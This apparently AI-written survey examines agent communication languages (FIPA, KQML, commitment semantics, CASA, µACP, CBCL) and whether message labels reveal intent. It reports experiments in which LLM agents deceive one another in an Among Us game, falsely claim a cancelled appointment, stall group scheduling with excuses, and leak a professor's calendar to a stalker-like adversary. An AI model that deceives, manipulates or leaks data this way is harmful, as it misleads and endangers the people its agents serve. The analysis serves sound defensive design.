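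*Contemporary Agent Technology* makes a stronger claim for the label, that `request` "leaves no doubt about the sender's intent". This is true in the sense that the label shows whether the sender is asking for something or reporting it. But the only intention it reveals is that the sender wants the receiver to do whatever the content specifies. Hardman uses "intent" to mean the goal of the interaction, so his claim and the survey's can both be true.

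The defenders' reply works well when the receiver reads the content and knows the vocabulary. `silo-agent` will find `launch-missile` in its message and can apply whatever rules its programmers have written for launches. FIPA's directory agent did much the same when it agreed to a search but refused to let `dummy` modify another agent's entry. In these cases, the receiver learns from the label that an action is requested and from the content which action it is, so the label doesn't need to convey both.

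Software that has to act on a message without reading its content, such as a router or a filter with no parser for the content language, cannot use the label request to tell a dangerous command from a calendar update. KQML's designers expected that some software would have to handle messages this way. *The KQML Language* describes optional fields for the content's language, its ontology and even a topic within that ontology, so that the surrounding software can route the message by subject. FIPA kept the language and ontology fields but has no standard field for the topic.

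Fields like these can be much more informative than the performative. Suppose that 10 of the 60 requests in the company's log name an ontology for managing the platform, and that all five dangerous messages are among them. The label and the ontology together would remove about 0.186 of the 0.286 bits of uncertainty, or 65%, and blocking those 10 requests would stop only five harmless messages. The ontology would help less in JADE, where `where-is-agent` and `shutdown-platform` belong to the same ontology.

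Some software may not even read the performative. FIPA's specification for transporting messages divides each message into an envelope, which holds the information needed for delivery, and a body, which holds the performative and the content. Hardman's comparison treats the label as the envelope, but FIPA puts it in the body.

A recent proposal for agents puts more on the outside. Cowles, in *Agent Envelope Exchange (AEE)*, an Internet-Draft that is not a standard, allows only five types of message: `task`, `result`, `event`, `error` and `stream`. Every request for work is a `task`, so the types are even coarser than FIPA's. But each message must also have an `intent` field, separate from the data needed for the job. In one of Cowles's examples, a manager agent sends a `task` with this intent:

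```
ops.backup.status.check
```

A filter could let this message through and hold one whose intent was `ops.backup.delete`, without reading the rest of either. This resolves Hardman's objection about the missile and the calendar, provided that senders fill in the field honestly. Cowles calls the intent the "semantic purpose" of a message, but in this example it gives only an action and its subject, not the reason the manager wants to know about the backups.

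Reading the content may not be enough either, because the content doesn't always name the action. FIPA notes that the content of a `cancel` message may be implicit when its other fields refer to an earlier message. A filter would then have to find that earlier message to know what the sender no longer wants.

The problem is more common in ordinary language. The largest change Šekrst and Karlić found between 2023 and 2025 was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from prompts that named the requested action to prompts that only implied it. A user might write "Here's the song" and leave ChatGPT to infer that it should translate the lyrics. If people and agents write to other agents this way, a filter has to infer the action from the context, as the receiver does, and may infer a different one.

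Hardman's example makes the defenders' task easier than it often is, because launching a missile and updating a calendar are different actions. Suppose two agents each send a request to change the password on Ana's account. Ana's agent sends one because she has forgotten the old password, and a thief's agent sends the other to lock her out. Both messages have the same label and ask for the same action. Ben's agent could distinguish them only by finding out who sent each message or what the change was for. Hardman wants his own categories to convey the second kind of information.

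### The same kinds of message for opposite ends

One experiment used the party game *Among Us* to test how far message types differ between agents with opposing aims. Most players are crewmates, who have tasks to complete, and a few are impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without being found out. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players discuss whom they suspect and then vote on whether to eject anyone.

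Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this into a text game in which the language model Llama 3.2 controlled every player. They ran 1,100 games with four to eight players each, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. Google's model Gemini then sorted 34,882 utterances from the meetings into Searle's five classes. For example, "Let's all check Electrical next" is a directive, and "I saw Red in Storage right before the report" is a representative, or statement.

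| Class | Crewmates | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Directives | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Representatives | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Promises and expressions of feeling made up the rest, and no agent made a declaration. The difference between the roles is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with almost 35,000 utterances even a tiny difference can be significant.

A player would have gained very little from it. Suppose one speaker in five is an impostor. After hearing a directive, a listener who knew these percentages should lower their estimate of the chance that the speaker is an impostor from 20% to 19.8%. After hearing a representative, they should raise it to about 46%. That is a useful clue, but fewer than one utterance in a hundred would be a representative, so a filter that flagged every representative would still miss more than 98% of what impostors said.

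Milkowski and Weninger also had Gemini label deceptive utterances by method. About 91% were equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Games with more equivocation tended to have a higher share of directives (a correlation of 0.57), and they conclude that the agents mostly deceived each other while still talking in the usual task-oriented way.

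The exact percentages are doubtful, however, because the coding was unstable. Gemini labelled the full set three times and gave only 40.9% of the utterances the same label every time. Each of the other 59.1% must have been labelled a non-directive at least once, so non-directives averaged at least 19.7% per run, many more than the final figures show.

Two human coders labelled a sample of 50 utterances and agreed on 72% of them, so for at least 14 of the 50, at least one of them chose a label other than "directive". The variation between Gemini's runs is much larger than the 1.2-point gap between crewmates and impostors, though Milkowski and Weninger describe it as minor. A more reliable coder might have found a bigger difference between the roles, or none.

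The players were also all copies of one model from 2024, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models might give themselves away less, or in other ways. But better coding wouldn't remove the basic difficulty for the other players, because "Let's all check Electrical next" could come from a crewmate looking for a body or an impostor leading everyone away from one.

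## Whether a receiver can check what a message claims

When Ben's agent informs Ana's agent that Ben is free at 11:00, it is supposed to believe this. Ana's agent sees only the message, so it cannot check whether Ben's agent does. FIPA required every agent that claims to conform to follow its definitions. But in the annex to its act library, it conceded that it had not solved conformance testing, which means showing "in an unambiguous way" that a particular program is correct under the formal model, and left that for later work.

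### What a test would require

Checking the form of a message is easy, because a parser can do it. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge asked what it would take to check the meaning. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, looked for definitions that would let an independent observer determine whether an agent conforms, and Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, kept the same requirement. Between the two, Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treated the condition on the sender as a specification for a program. A test would then go like this:

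1. Take the condition, such as "the sender believes φ".
2. Determine which states of the sender's program count as believing φ.
3. Prove that the program is in one of those states whenever it sends the message.

Step 3 is ordinary program verification. FIPA's language fails at step 2, because nobody had a general method for working out a program's beliefs and intentions from its code and variables. Vieira and colleagues give the example of an old program wrapped in an agent so that it can exchange FIPA messages. Nothing defines when the old program believes something, so nobody can prove that it does.

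Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that researchers on distributed systems had already defined in terms of program states. Two states of the whole system look the same to an agent if its own program is at the same point in its code with the same values in memory. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every state that looks the same to it as the present one:

```
Kᵢφ is true in state g  if and only if
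φ is true in every state g' that looks the same as g to agent i
```

Suppose Ben's diary shows nothing at 11:00. His agent knows that he is free only if he is free in every state in which the diary looks like this. If Ben sometimes makes appointments without writing them down, the agent does not know that he is free and may not send the `inform`. This condition is stricter than FIPA's rule, which requires only belief.

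Wooldridge's language also includes `commit`, an act that FIPA lacks. An agent may send it only if it knows, in the same sense, that it will perform the action before a stated condition becomes true. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept rather than a rival standard.

Later work made such proofs more practical. In *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification*, Huget and Wooldridge (2004) used model checking, which automatically tests a system with finitely many states against a specification. Vieira and colleagues solved step 2 for one programming language, AgentSpeak, in which each agent has an explicit store of beliefs. They acknowledge that their result formally covers only agents written in that language.

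A developer or a certifying body could use these methods, but Ana's agent can't if it has only a message from another company's software. Reed, Norman and Jennings (2002) point out in *Negotiating the Semantics of Agent Communication Languages* that it can't even tell which definition of `inform` the other side follows. Of the three definitions of asserting they compare, those in FIPA and KQML require the sender to believe the content, while the one in a system called KAoS does not. They suggest that agents vote on what their labels will mean before they start talking. This would prevent honest misunderstandings, though an agent could vote for a definition that requires sincerity and then lie.

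### Meaning that both sides can see

Munindar Singh, another computer scientist, wanted to remove mental states from the definitions altogether. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argues that definitions based on mental states do not suit independent agents from different builders, because nobody can determine such agents' beliefs and intentions in a uniform way. In *Communication Theory*, a set of lecture slides from 2018, Singh adds that one designer could know what another designer's agents believe only under unrealistic assumptions, such as a single designer controlling all the designs. Singh calls a message's meaning private if it depends on what is inside an agent, and public if everyone concerned can work it out from what they observe.

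*A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language* (Pitt and Mamdani, 1999) makes a message's meaning public by defining it by the message's place in a protocol. Under this kind of definition, a `request` in a `fipa-request` conversation is a message that the receiver must answer with one of the permitted replies. Anyone with a copy of the conversation can check whether the receiver did so. Pitt and Mamdani use mental attitudes separately, to link what an agent "thinks" about a message to how it responds.

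Receiving messages in the right order does not show that their claims are true. Ben's agent could send `agree` and then `inform` that it has moved the meeting, without changing the diary. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), a set of position statements by nine researchers, makes a similar point about banks. A traditional protocol for settling a trade specifies which messages the banks exchange, but not that settlement discharges what they owe each other.

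### What mental states are still good for

Mental-state definitions can guide someone who is building an agent even if nobody outside can enforce them. Ben's programmer can apply the rule that an agent must believe what it asserts by having the agent look in the diary before it sends an `inform`. Singh criticizes the definitions but grants that beliefs and intentions are a natural way to describe how an agent reasons. Frank Dignum, one of the nine researchers in Chopra and colleagues, also argues that if agents agree on when each type of message is appropriate, they do not have to agree on an exact protocol as well, and can be more flexible.

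One experiment suggests that even FIPA's fussier conditions have some use. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Vidushi Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents built on language models arrange meetings between a professor and students. When both agents ran on GPT-5.4, arranging a meeting with a single student took an average of 162 messages, although a few would have been enough. The agents kept exchanging acknowledgements and pleasantries after they had booked the time. FIPA does not allow an agent to inform another of something it believes the other already accepts, so a strictly conforming agent would have stopped repeating the agreed time.

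The same rule can also block useful messages. At the end of a long negotiation, Ana's agent might want to say "So it's 11:30" to put on record what both sides already know, but FIPA's rule for `inform` does not allow this.

The defence works best when one team builds all the agents, or when everyone has a reason to be honest. It is weaker for agents built on language models. Chugh and colleagues think it is untenable to assume that agents with opaque inner workings have formally specified beliefs and intentions.

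### Commitments instead of beliefs

Singh's alternative was to define messages by the social commitments they create. A social commitment is a publicly recorded obligation of one agent to another, and has four parts:

```
C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)
```

The debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. When a merchant offers goods for sale, for example, the merchant takes on this commitment:

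```
C(merchant, customer, payment, delivery)
```

Once the customer pays, the condition is met and the merchant owes delivery unconditionally, which is written C(merchant, customer, true, delivery). Delivering the goods discharges the commitment. If the merchant misses a delivery deadline, it breaks the commitment. According to Chopra and colleagues, agents can create or change commitments only by explicit communication, so privately planning to deliver something does not create a commitment.

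FIPA's main acts could be redefined along these lines, with i as the sender and j as the receiver:

| Message | Effect on the public record |
|---|---|
| `inform` that φ | C(i, j, true, φ): the sender answers to the receiver for the truth of φ. |
| `request` for a | No commitment yet. The sender invites the receiver to take on C(j, i, true, Done(a)). |
| `agree` to a | C(i, j, true, Done(a)) |
| `propose` to do a if φ | C(i, j, the receiver accepts ∧ φ, Done(a)) |
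| `refuse` to do a | No commitment. The invitation lapses. |

This simple version would also need deadlines to be usable. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, who developed definitions of this kind, therefore attach a time interval to the content.

The change removes two oddities in FIPA's formulas. An unwilling agent can send `refuse` without having to believe that the action is impossible. A `propose` creates a new obligation, so the receiver cannot already believe its content. Before the change it could, because a proposal only stated intentions.

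The new `inform` is more controversial. If Ben's agent reports from an old diary that he is free when he is at the dentist, the agent has broken a commitment, even though it believed what it said. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, two more of the nine, doubt that asserting something is a matter of obligation. They accept that an assertion ought to be true, but only in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. Munindar Singh replies that a single theory can cover both practical commitments to do things and "dialectical" commitments to stand by what one has said.

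### Deciding whether Ben's agent broke its word

Suppose the budget review is still at 10:00, and at 08:40 Ben's agent offers to move it to 11:30. It will make the change by 09:30 if Ana's agent accepts by 09:00 and Room 4 is free. The offer creates this commitment:

```
C(ben-agent, ana-agent,
  accepted by 09:00 ∧ Room 4 free at 11:30,
  review moved to 11:30 by 09:30)
```

The meeting does not move, and Ana complains to Carla, who manages the office. Carla looks at the record:

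| Time | Entry | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40 | Ben's agent sends `propose`. | Depends on acceptance and the room |
| 08:52 | Ana's agent sends `accept-proposal`. | Depends on the room |
| 08:53 | The booking system shows that Room 4 is free at 11:30. | Unconditional |
| 09:30 | The shared calendar still has the review at 10:00. | Broken |

Carla can decide against Ben's agent without knowing what it believed or intended. If Ana's agent had accepted at 09:05, or if someone else had booked Room 4, the condition would not have been met and Ben's agent would have had no obligation.

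FIPA's definition can lead to the opposite verdict. If Ben's agent intended to move the review but its server crashed at 09:10, its proposal was sincere and therefore proper, but it broke its commitment. Suppose instead that the agent never intended to move the review, but Ben happened to move it himself at 09:15. The proposal was insincere, but Ana got what the agent had promised, and Carla has no broken commitment to deal with.

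To base her decision on the record, Carla needs to know which clock counts, that the messages are genuine, and that both sides accept the booking system as the authority on Room 4. Messages can also cross. If Ben's agent withdrew its offer at 08:51 and Ana's agent accepted at 08:52, before the withdrawal arrived, their records of what was agreed would differ. Amit Chopra and Singh have formalised rules for handling commitments that avoid such disagreements.

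Dignum objects that commitments only move the problem elsewhere, since nothing in their definition makes an agent keep them. Chopra answers that commitments were never meant to enforce themselves. A commitment defines for everyone what counts as failure, and an institution must decide whether to punish the agent, warn it or do nothing. This seems right but incomplete. Jamal Bentahar, also one of the nine, points out that an agent can keep all its commitments and still misbehave, for example by using unauthorised means to fulfil them.

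All nine nevertheless agree that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable for open systems, in which anyone may supply an agent. Several of them invented the alternatives, so they are not neutral. FIPA had looked for an alternative in about 2001 or 2002, when it invited proposals based on public facts rather than mental states. Jones and Colombetti both responded, but FIPA kept its original approach and made it the standard.

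### When the sender has authority

In FIPA's language, a request from Ben's manager has the same label and formal definition as a request from a stranger. In ordinary life, the manager's request may oblige Ben to do something, while he can ignore the stranger's.

Reed and colleagues explain the difference using a legal theory by Lindahl. An agent may have permission to bring about an outcome, to bring about its opposite, or to stay passive. It must have at least one of these permissions, so there are seven possible positions. Before anyone asks it to move the review, Ben's agent has all three permissions. A stranger's request does not change this, but an order from a superior leaves only the permission to move it, which amounts to an obligation. An authority can also increase an agent's freedom by permitting something the authority had forbidden.

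Fornara and Colombetti put the authority in what they call the institutional framework, meaning the roles, powers and rules that the participants recognise. Anyone can say "the auction is open", but only someone in the role of auctioneer has the power to open it by saying so. Ben's company could treat requests in a similar way, with a rule like this:

```
request(i, j, a) ∧ Power(i, j, a)  →  C(j, i, true, Done(a))
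```

`Power(i, j, a)` is made-up notation meaning that the company has authorised i to require action a of j. If the manager's agent has this power over work meetings, its request to move the budget review immediately commits Ben's agent to doing so. The same agent's request to move Ben's dental appointment is only an invitation, as is any request from a stranger.

Carla would then need the company's list of roles and powers as well as the messages. Such a list is hard to write. Fornara and Colombetti name several unsolved problems, including how to define an order as an act of its own, how to assign and withdraw powers, and what happens when two institutions regulate the same action. Jones and Artikis suspect that designers will have to represent institutional power explicitly, in addition to commitments.

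Agents built on language models can act on a message without checking the sender's authority. In one of Chugh and colleagues' experiments, an agent that wanted a particular meeting time falsely told another agent that its existing appointment at that time had been cancelled. This worked in every run when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20 to 30% of runs when one of them used Claude Opus 4.8. The difference may overstate Opus's resistance, because the researchers had refined their attack on the GPT-5.4 agents. Some agents deleted the appointment even though they had recognised that nobody had verified the cancellation.

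The message itself looks harmless, and an agent can't judge it without information about who is entitled to cancel what. For example, Chugh and colleagues write that a course instructor's agent might be allowed to announce a deadline change when a student's agent is not. Stronger models might be more likely to treat the message with suspicion, but they would need this information too.

### Shared records and norms in 2026

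CoordX, a system for keeping shared records without a central server, implements something close to Singh's commitments in working software. Each party signs its entries, and everyone adopts the same short set of rules for interpreting them. In the main example from *CoordX Types*, several people have to approve a document in a fixed order. The rules reject a decision made out of turn and show who owes the next one. Once Ana has approved the document, her obligation disappears and Ben's appears. Each party works this out on its own machine from the signed entries, so it does not have to take another's word for it.

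According to the white paper, other agents cannot check the mental states that give a message its meaning in FIPA's language. FIPA's logic also includes first-order logic, so no program can decide for every statement whether it is logically valid. But CoordX's rule language is limited enough that every calculation is certain to finish.

This approach has its own gaps, some of which would affect Carla. The rules have no access to a clock, so somebody would have to post a signed entry at 09:30 to record that the deadline had passed. If two parties act from the same point in the record, both entries may count, and the rules can only flag the conflict. In the current version, if the software fails to evaluate an obligation, the obligation disappears without warning and the record shows that nobody owes anything.

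Chugh and colleagues assume that an agent cannot judge another agent's sincerity. They propose a "social harness", software that sits between an agent and the others it deals with. It would verify identities, keep messages in order, screen them for suspicious claims and apply shared norms. Each agent would also keep a signed, tamper-evident record of its conversations, so that an institution could investigate afterwards and, if necessary, restrict an offender's access.

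Chugh and colleagues' experiment on stalling shows why norms might help. A professor's agent tried to arrange a meeting with five teaching assistants in a group conversation. When all the agents were honest and used GPT-5.4, they succeeded in 60% of runs. When one of them kept making excuses, the others booked the meeting in only 10%. Nobody had told the agents how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. Under a rule that four out of five was enough, the professor's agent could have booked a time without deciding whether the excuses were genuine. They did not test the harness, so it is not yet known how much such rules would improve the results.

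### The reason behind a commitment

A commitment specifies a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result, but not the creditor's reason for wanting that result. Ana may want the review at 11:30 because of her train, or because she knows a rival cannot attend then. Ben's agent would take on the same commitment in either case, and Carla would judge it the same way.

Chugh and colleagues tried an attack that exploits this. Several students' agents each asked a professor's agent when the professor was free on a particular weekday. Each question was normal for arranging a meeting, but an adversary was collecting the answers to reconstruct the professor's whole week, as a stalker might. The professor's agent gave out the free times and the names of calendar events in every run. It could have signed every answer and kept every promise without learning what the answers were for.

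Ben's agent could ask for a reason before it agrees. Under the commitment-based definition of `inform`, Ana's agent would then be accountable for the truth of its reply. If Ana's agent replied that her train gets in at 10:30, Carla could check the timetable, but she could not check whether the train was why Ana wanted the meeting moved.

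## Finer, smaller and extensible sets of message types

Some designers have tried to improve on FIPA's 22 acts by adding types, cutting them to a handful, or letting agents invent new ones as they go. One test of each proposal is whether software could distinguish, from the type label alone, a request to launch a missile from a request to update a calendar.

### A hierarchy of types in CASA

A larger set of types is a burden if programmers have to write separate rules for every one of them. Kremer, in *Implementing Social Norms using Policies*, describes a way round this in CASA, a platform from the University of Calgary on which researchers can try out different ways for agents to communicate. CASA arranges its types in a hierarchy that Kremer designed with Flores and La Fournie. Part of it looks like this:

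```
petition
└── request

ack
└── reply
    ├── agree
    ├── refuse
    └── notunderstood
```

An `ack` acknowledges a message. `request`, `agree` and `refuse` are also kinds of `inform`, so a type can belong to more than one branch. In FIPA's scheme, by contrast, `inform` and `request` are separate basic acts.

A policy, Kremer's term for a rule about a message type, also applies to every type below that one. For example, the policy for `petition` commits the receiver to reply. It covers requests because every request is a petition. If someone later added a type `beg` under `petition`, the policy would cover it too, without a new rule.

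Several policies can apply to the same message. In one version of the rules, an `inform` obliges the receiver to acknowledge it, and a `request` obliges the receiver to reply. The `inform` policy also applies to a `request`, so a `request` creates both obligations, but one reply fulfils both because a reply is a kind of acknowledgement.

Inheritance of this kind could help Ben's company, whose filter held messages labelled `request` but missed `request-when`, `subscribe` and `proxy`. If a designer put all of these under `petition`, one rule would catch them. The rule would still treat a request to launch a missile and a request to update a calendar alike, because both are petitions.

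CASA deals with this by adding a second label, the `act` field, which describes the action. In one of Kremer's examples, an agent asks another for a list of the files in its current directory. With the names changed, the message is:

```
(request
  :act execute
  :sender ana-agent
  :receiver ben-agent
  :language "bash shell script"
  :content "ls")
```

Ben's agent is now committed to considering the request, which it does privately, and then replying. If it agrees, it takes on two more commitments, to run the command and then to propose to Ana's agent that the job is done.

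CASA's policies can match the `act` field as well as the performative, and acts have their own hierarchy. A company could therefore let through requests with the act `move_meeting` and hold those with `launch_missile`. CASA passes the test here only because the sender has copied the action's name from the content into a label.

It also depends on how specific the act is. The command `ls` only lists files. If Ana's agent replaced it in the message's content with `rm -r *`, which deletes them, the message would still be a `request` with the act `execute`.

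### Borrowing more verbs from human language

FIPA has no act for giving advice. An agent that wants to recommend a hotel has to send an `inform` or a `request`, neither of which quite fits. *The Design of Communicative Act Libraries* (Serrano and Ossowski, 2002) proposes a method for designing extra acts that should be expressive enough for the application that needs them but also reusable in others. The paper illustrates the method with a small catalogue of acts for advising, and its sources include Anna Wierzbicka's dictionary of English speech-act verbs.

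With such a catalogue, a receiver could tell advice from a request, which people are usually less free to ignore. But advice to launch a missile would have the same label as advice to move a meeting. To separate the two, a designer would have to add acts for particular subjects, which would make the catalogue less reusable.

Jiang and Huhns (2005), in *An Approach to Broaden the Semantic Coverage of ACL Speech Acts*, wanted to cover nearly everything that people do with words. They started from a classification of about 4,800 speech-act verbs by the linguists Ballmer and Brennenstuhl, who had worked in German and translated the verbs into English. Since no programmer could use 4,800 labels, Jiang and Huhns grouped them into four models and wrote definitions in FIPA's logic:

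| Model | What the speaker does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Expresses a feeling | Love, anger, hesitation |
| Enaction | Tries to get the hearer to do something | Asking for, encouraging, warning |
| Interaction | Competes with the hearer for control of the exchange | Following or breaking an institution's rules |
| Dialogic | Takes part in an orderly, cooperative conversation | Accepting, refusing, ending a discussion |

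Requests belong to the enaction model, which has only two subdivisions. Positive enactions encourage an action and negative ones discourage it. A request to launch a missile and a request to update a calendar are therefore both positive enactions. Jiang and Huhns divide emotions much more finely, reducing 155 emotion verbs to 11 basic units, including separate ones for "nervous" and "shocked".

Using all 4,800 verbs as labels would not help much with the missile either. Verbs such as "order", "beg" and "invite" describe how a speaker asks for something without identifying what it is. They could still help a receiver that treats orders and invitations differently. Jiang and Huhns deliberately leave anything specific to a subject area to the content, as FIPA does.

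Jiang and Huhns's definition of an enaction is also too narrow to replace `request`. As they explain it, the sender must believe that the receiver can perform the action *but does not want to*. Ana's agent could therefore not use an enaction to ask Ben's agent to move the meeting if it thought Ben's agent was willing. Jiang and Huhns had not yet deployed their language. They planned to have a small group of users encode the same conversations in both languages and say which they preferred.

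### Four verbs instead of 22

Small devices such as sensors may have less than 100 kilobytes of memory and a very slow connection, so FIPA's long text messages are a poor fit. *µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) describes a language designed for these devices, with only four verbs. `PING` checks whether another agent is reachable, `TELL` passes on information, `ASK` asks for something, and `OBSERVE` handles event notifications. Details go into optional fields and the payload, which is equivalent to FIPA's content.

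They translate FIPA's acts as follows:

| FIPA act | µACP version |
|---|---|
| `inform` | `TELL` |
| `query-if` | `ASK` |
| `request` | `ASK`, then a `TELL` from the receiver that the action is done |
| `subscribe` | `OBSERVE` |
| `not-understood` | `PING` with an option that reports the error |
| `proxy` | `ASK` or `TELL` with an option that names the original act |

The translation of `request` covers only the successful case, since the receiver may also refuse.

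Mallick and Chebolu prove that four verbs are enough for a large class of conversations. Let P be a FIPA protocol, τ(P) its translation, and T the set of message sequences that an observer could see:

```
T_FIPA(P) ⊆proj T_µACP(τ(P))
```

In words, every observable sequence of messages under the FIPA protocol has a counterpart under the translation. The abbreviation "proj" means that the comparison ignores the agents' internal steps. The theorem has two conditions:

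- **Finite state.** The conversation can be in only a finite number of different situations, such as "waiting for a reply" or "finished".
- **Bounded nesting.** There is a fixed limit, d, on how many conversations can be open inside one another.

The contract net for Ana's lunch meets both conditions. But if each caterer could call for bids from subcontractors, who could do the same in turn, with no limit on the number of levels, no finite-state translation could handle it, as Mallick and Chebolu acknowledge.

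The theorem is about whole messages, including the options and the payload, so it does not show that a reader can recover the FIPA act from the verb alone. In µACP, the question "Is Ben free at 11:00?" and the command "Launch missile 7" are both `ASK`. µACP therefore does worse on the test than FIPA, which at least has a separate label for yes-or-no questions.

In the invented log of 100 messages, 60 were requests, including all five dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of the other 40 were labelled `query-if` or `query-ref`. In µACP, all 80 would become `ASK`. A company that held every `ASK` would have to check 80 messages instead of 60. The label would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty about danger, down from 13%.

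Cutting FIPA's 22 labels to four verbs saves very little space. Four verbs need two bits, and 22 labels need five. µACP messages without options averaged 11 bytes (88 bits) in Mallick and Chebolu's tests, so the three extra bits would make them about 3% longer. Most of the saving must come from replacing text with a compact binary format. A small vocabulary may still mean less code to write. The eight types in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* are a reasonable compromise, since they combine FIPA's two kinds of question but keep `query` separate from `request`.

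### Types that agents teach each other

KQML let communities of users agree on new performatives, but *CoordX Types* notes that neither KQML nor FIPA's language checks an extension. Accepting one from a stranger is risky because a badly written or malicious definition could keep the receiver's software busy forever or change the meaning of a type it already uses.

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents a language in which agents can safely exchange such definitions. The language has eight core message types, including `tell`, `ask` and `reply`. Agents can add collections of new types, called dialects, and a dialect definition is itself an ordinary CBCL message.

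O'Connor's main example is a dialect for tracking parcels. The definition has five parts:

1. It opens with the dialect's name, `logistics`, the language it builds on, `cbcl`, and its author, a consortium.
2. It sets limits. Messages may be nested up to 16 levels deep and may grow to 4,096 characters, and checking the dialect may take up to a second.
3. It introduces a new type, `track-shipment`, which takes a package number and, optionally, a route and a priority.
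4. It gives a template for turning a `track-shipment` message into a core one. The result is a `tell` to the tracking service, containing a `shipment-request` with the same details. If the sender gives no priority, the template fills in "normal".
5. It shows one `track-shipment` message next to its translation, so that a receiver can check that its own software produces the same result.

An agent can ask another whether it knows `logistics` and, if not, send it the definition in a `teach` message. The receiver checks the definition against three rules before installing it:

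| Rule | Requirement | What the receiver rejects |
|---|---|---|
| R1, no recursion | No type may depend on itself, directly or through other types. | A `ping` that turns into a `pong`, which turns back into a `ping` |
| R2, resource bounds | The dialect must declare limits of at most 64 levels, 8,192 characters and one second. | A dialect that claims the right to 100 levels |
| R3, core preservation | No dialect may redefine a core type. | A new meaning for `tell` |

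The receiver also enforces the declared limits later, whenever it translates a message. O'Connor proved the main safety properties in Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof by computer. One theorem is that a simple parser can still read the language in exactly one way after the agent adds a dialect, provided the dialect passes R3 and has a name the agent does not already use.

Once both agents have the dialect, one can write:

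```
(lang logistics
  (track-shipment "PKG-8" :route "Leeds->York"))
```

The software then turns this into:

```
(tell @tracking-svc
  (shipment-request :package "PKG-8"
                    :route "Leeds->York"
                    :priority "normal")
  :domain logistics)
```

One dialect could define a type `move-meeting` and another `launch-missile`, and a filter could then separate them by label, but only before the translation. The core message above is a `tell`, although its sender is asking for something, so a filter that checked only core types could misclassify it as a report.

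The three rules would accept both dialects because the rules concern the form of a definition, not what its types are for. A malicious author could define a `move-meeting` type whose template produces a launch request. The receiver could discover this by reading the template, if it understood the template's vocabulary. O'Connor says that CBCL guarantees "syntactic safety but not semantic agreement" and leaves the effects of agents' actions outside its scope.

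Dialects can spread quickly. In O'Connor's simulation, each transmission had an 80% chance of succeeding, and a dialect reached all 100 agents in about three rounds. But an agent that learns `track-shipment` this way learns only how to translate it into a `shipment-request`, so a programmer still has to write the code that finds the parcel.

### How finely to divide requests

The log of 100 messages gives a rough idea of how much a finer division helps. Suppose 25 of the 60 messages labelled `request` were really questions, all harmless, and the other 35 were commands. Suppose also that eight of the commands, including the five dangerous ones, would have had a label such as `change-access` in a set of types written for the company. The company holds every message with the riskiest label:

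| Label the company holds | Messages held | Harmless ones among them | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ASK` | 80 | 75 | 6% |
| `request` | 60 | 55 | 13% |
| `command` | 35 | 30 | 28% |
| `change-access` | 8 | 3 | 73% |

Splitting `request` into `query` and `command` nearly halves the number of messages to check, but a command to launch a missile is still in the same class as a command to update a calendar. The big improvement comes with a label for particular actions. (These figures assume honest labels and harmless questions.)

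In *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, Singh and two co-authors favour message types written for a particular application. They argue that a handful of general formats is bound to be too limited, because there may be as many sets of acts as there are systems of agents. Their example of a purchase has three types, `Request`, `Shipment` and `Payment`, each with its own list of required details. A seller's software can recognise a payment from the label alone.

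The cost of such labels is clearest in the hospital example from *A mechanism for discovering semantic relationships among agent communication protocols*. Its type for changing a patient's medicine has this definition, slightly simplified:

```
A-MedicineModify ≡ Request whose content is an Overwrite of Medicine
```

The sign ≡ means that any request with such content belongs to the type, and no other message does. A receiver that can read the content could therefore work out the label. The label saves time and helps software that can't read the content, but such software can't check whether the label is correct.

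`A-MedicineModify` also does not distinguish a safe change from a dangerous one. A dose increase from 5 to 6 milligrams would have the same label as one from 5 to 50. The hospital could add a type for large increases, but "large" depends on the drug and the patient. A designer who kept adding types for such cases would eventually copy most of the prescription into the label.

Specific labels are also harder to share. The purchase protocol's `Request` means an order for an item, so an agent that knows only FIPA's `request` would misunderstand it. The same three researchers point out that even "quote" can mean either the last price on a stock exchange or an offer to sell. *CoordX Types* avoids such confusion by identifying each type with a digest, a code computed from its exact text, and using its name only for display. But two companies that wrote their calendar types separately would have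 different types, even if their rules had the same effect.

In the hospital system, agents from organisations that use different message types communicate through the general classes they share. For example, another hospital's agent that is unfamiliar with `A-MedicineModify` can still recognise the message as a `request`.

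## Sorting messages by purpose instead of type

Hardman objected that FIPA's labels can't distinguish a missile launch from a calendar update. He wants to label interactions by what the parties come together to do. His scheme, Syntelos, is a tree of purposes, each written as a path from general to specific, like a file path. For example, `/align/meet` covers finding a time to meet and belongs to `/align`, which covers coordination in general.

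### The eight roots

| Root | What the parties want to do | One of Hardman's examples |
|---|---|---|
| `/relate` | Make or keep up a human connection for its own sake | `/relate/chat`: catching up with a friend |
| `/share` | Pass on, create or check knowledge and culture | `/share/ask`: asking about the weather |
| `/care` | Look after a living being | `/care/treat`: prescribing medication |
| `/serve` | Use skilled labour to change or maintain physical things | `/serve/repair`: fixing a leak |
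| `/align` | Coordinate time, place, movement or logistics | `/align/meet`: sending a calendar invitation |
| `/trade` | Exchange ownership, rights or value | `/trade/swap`: buying a book |
| `/operate` | Manage agents or systems | `/operate/actuate`: turning on smart lights |
| `/govern` | Establish order, truth, permission or consensus | `/govern/vote`: casting a ballot |

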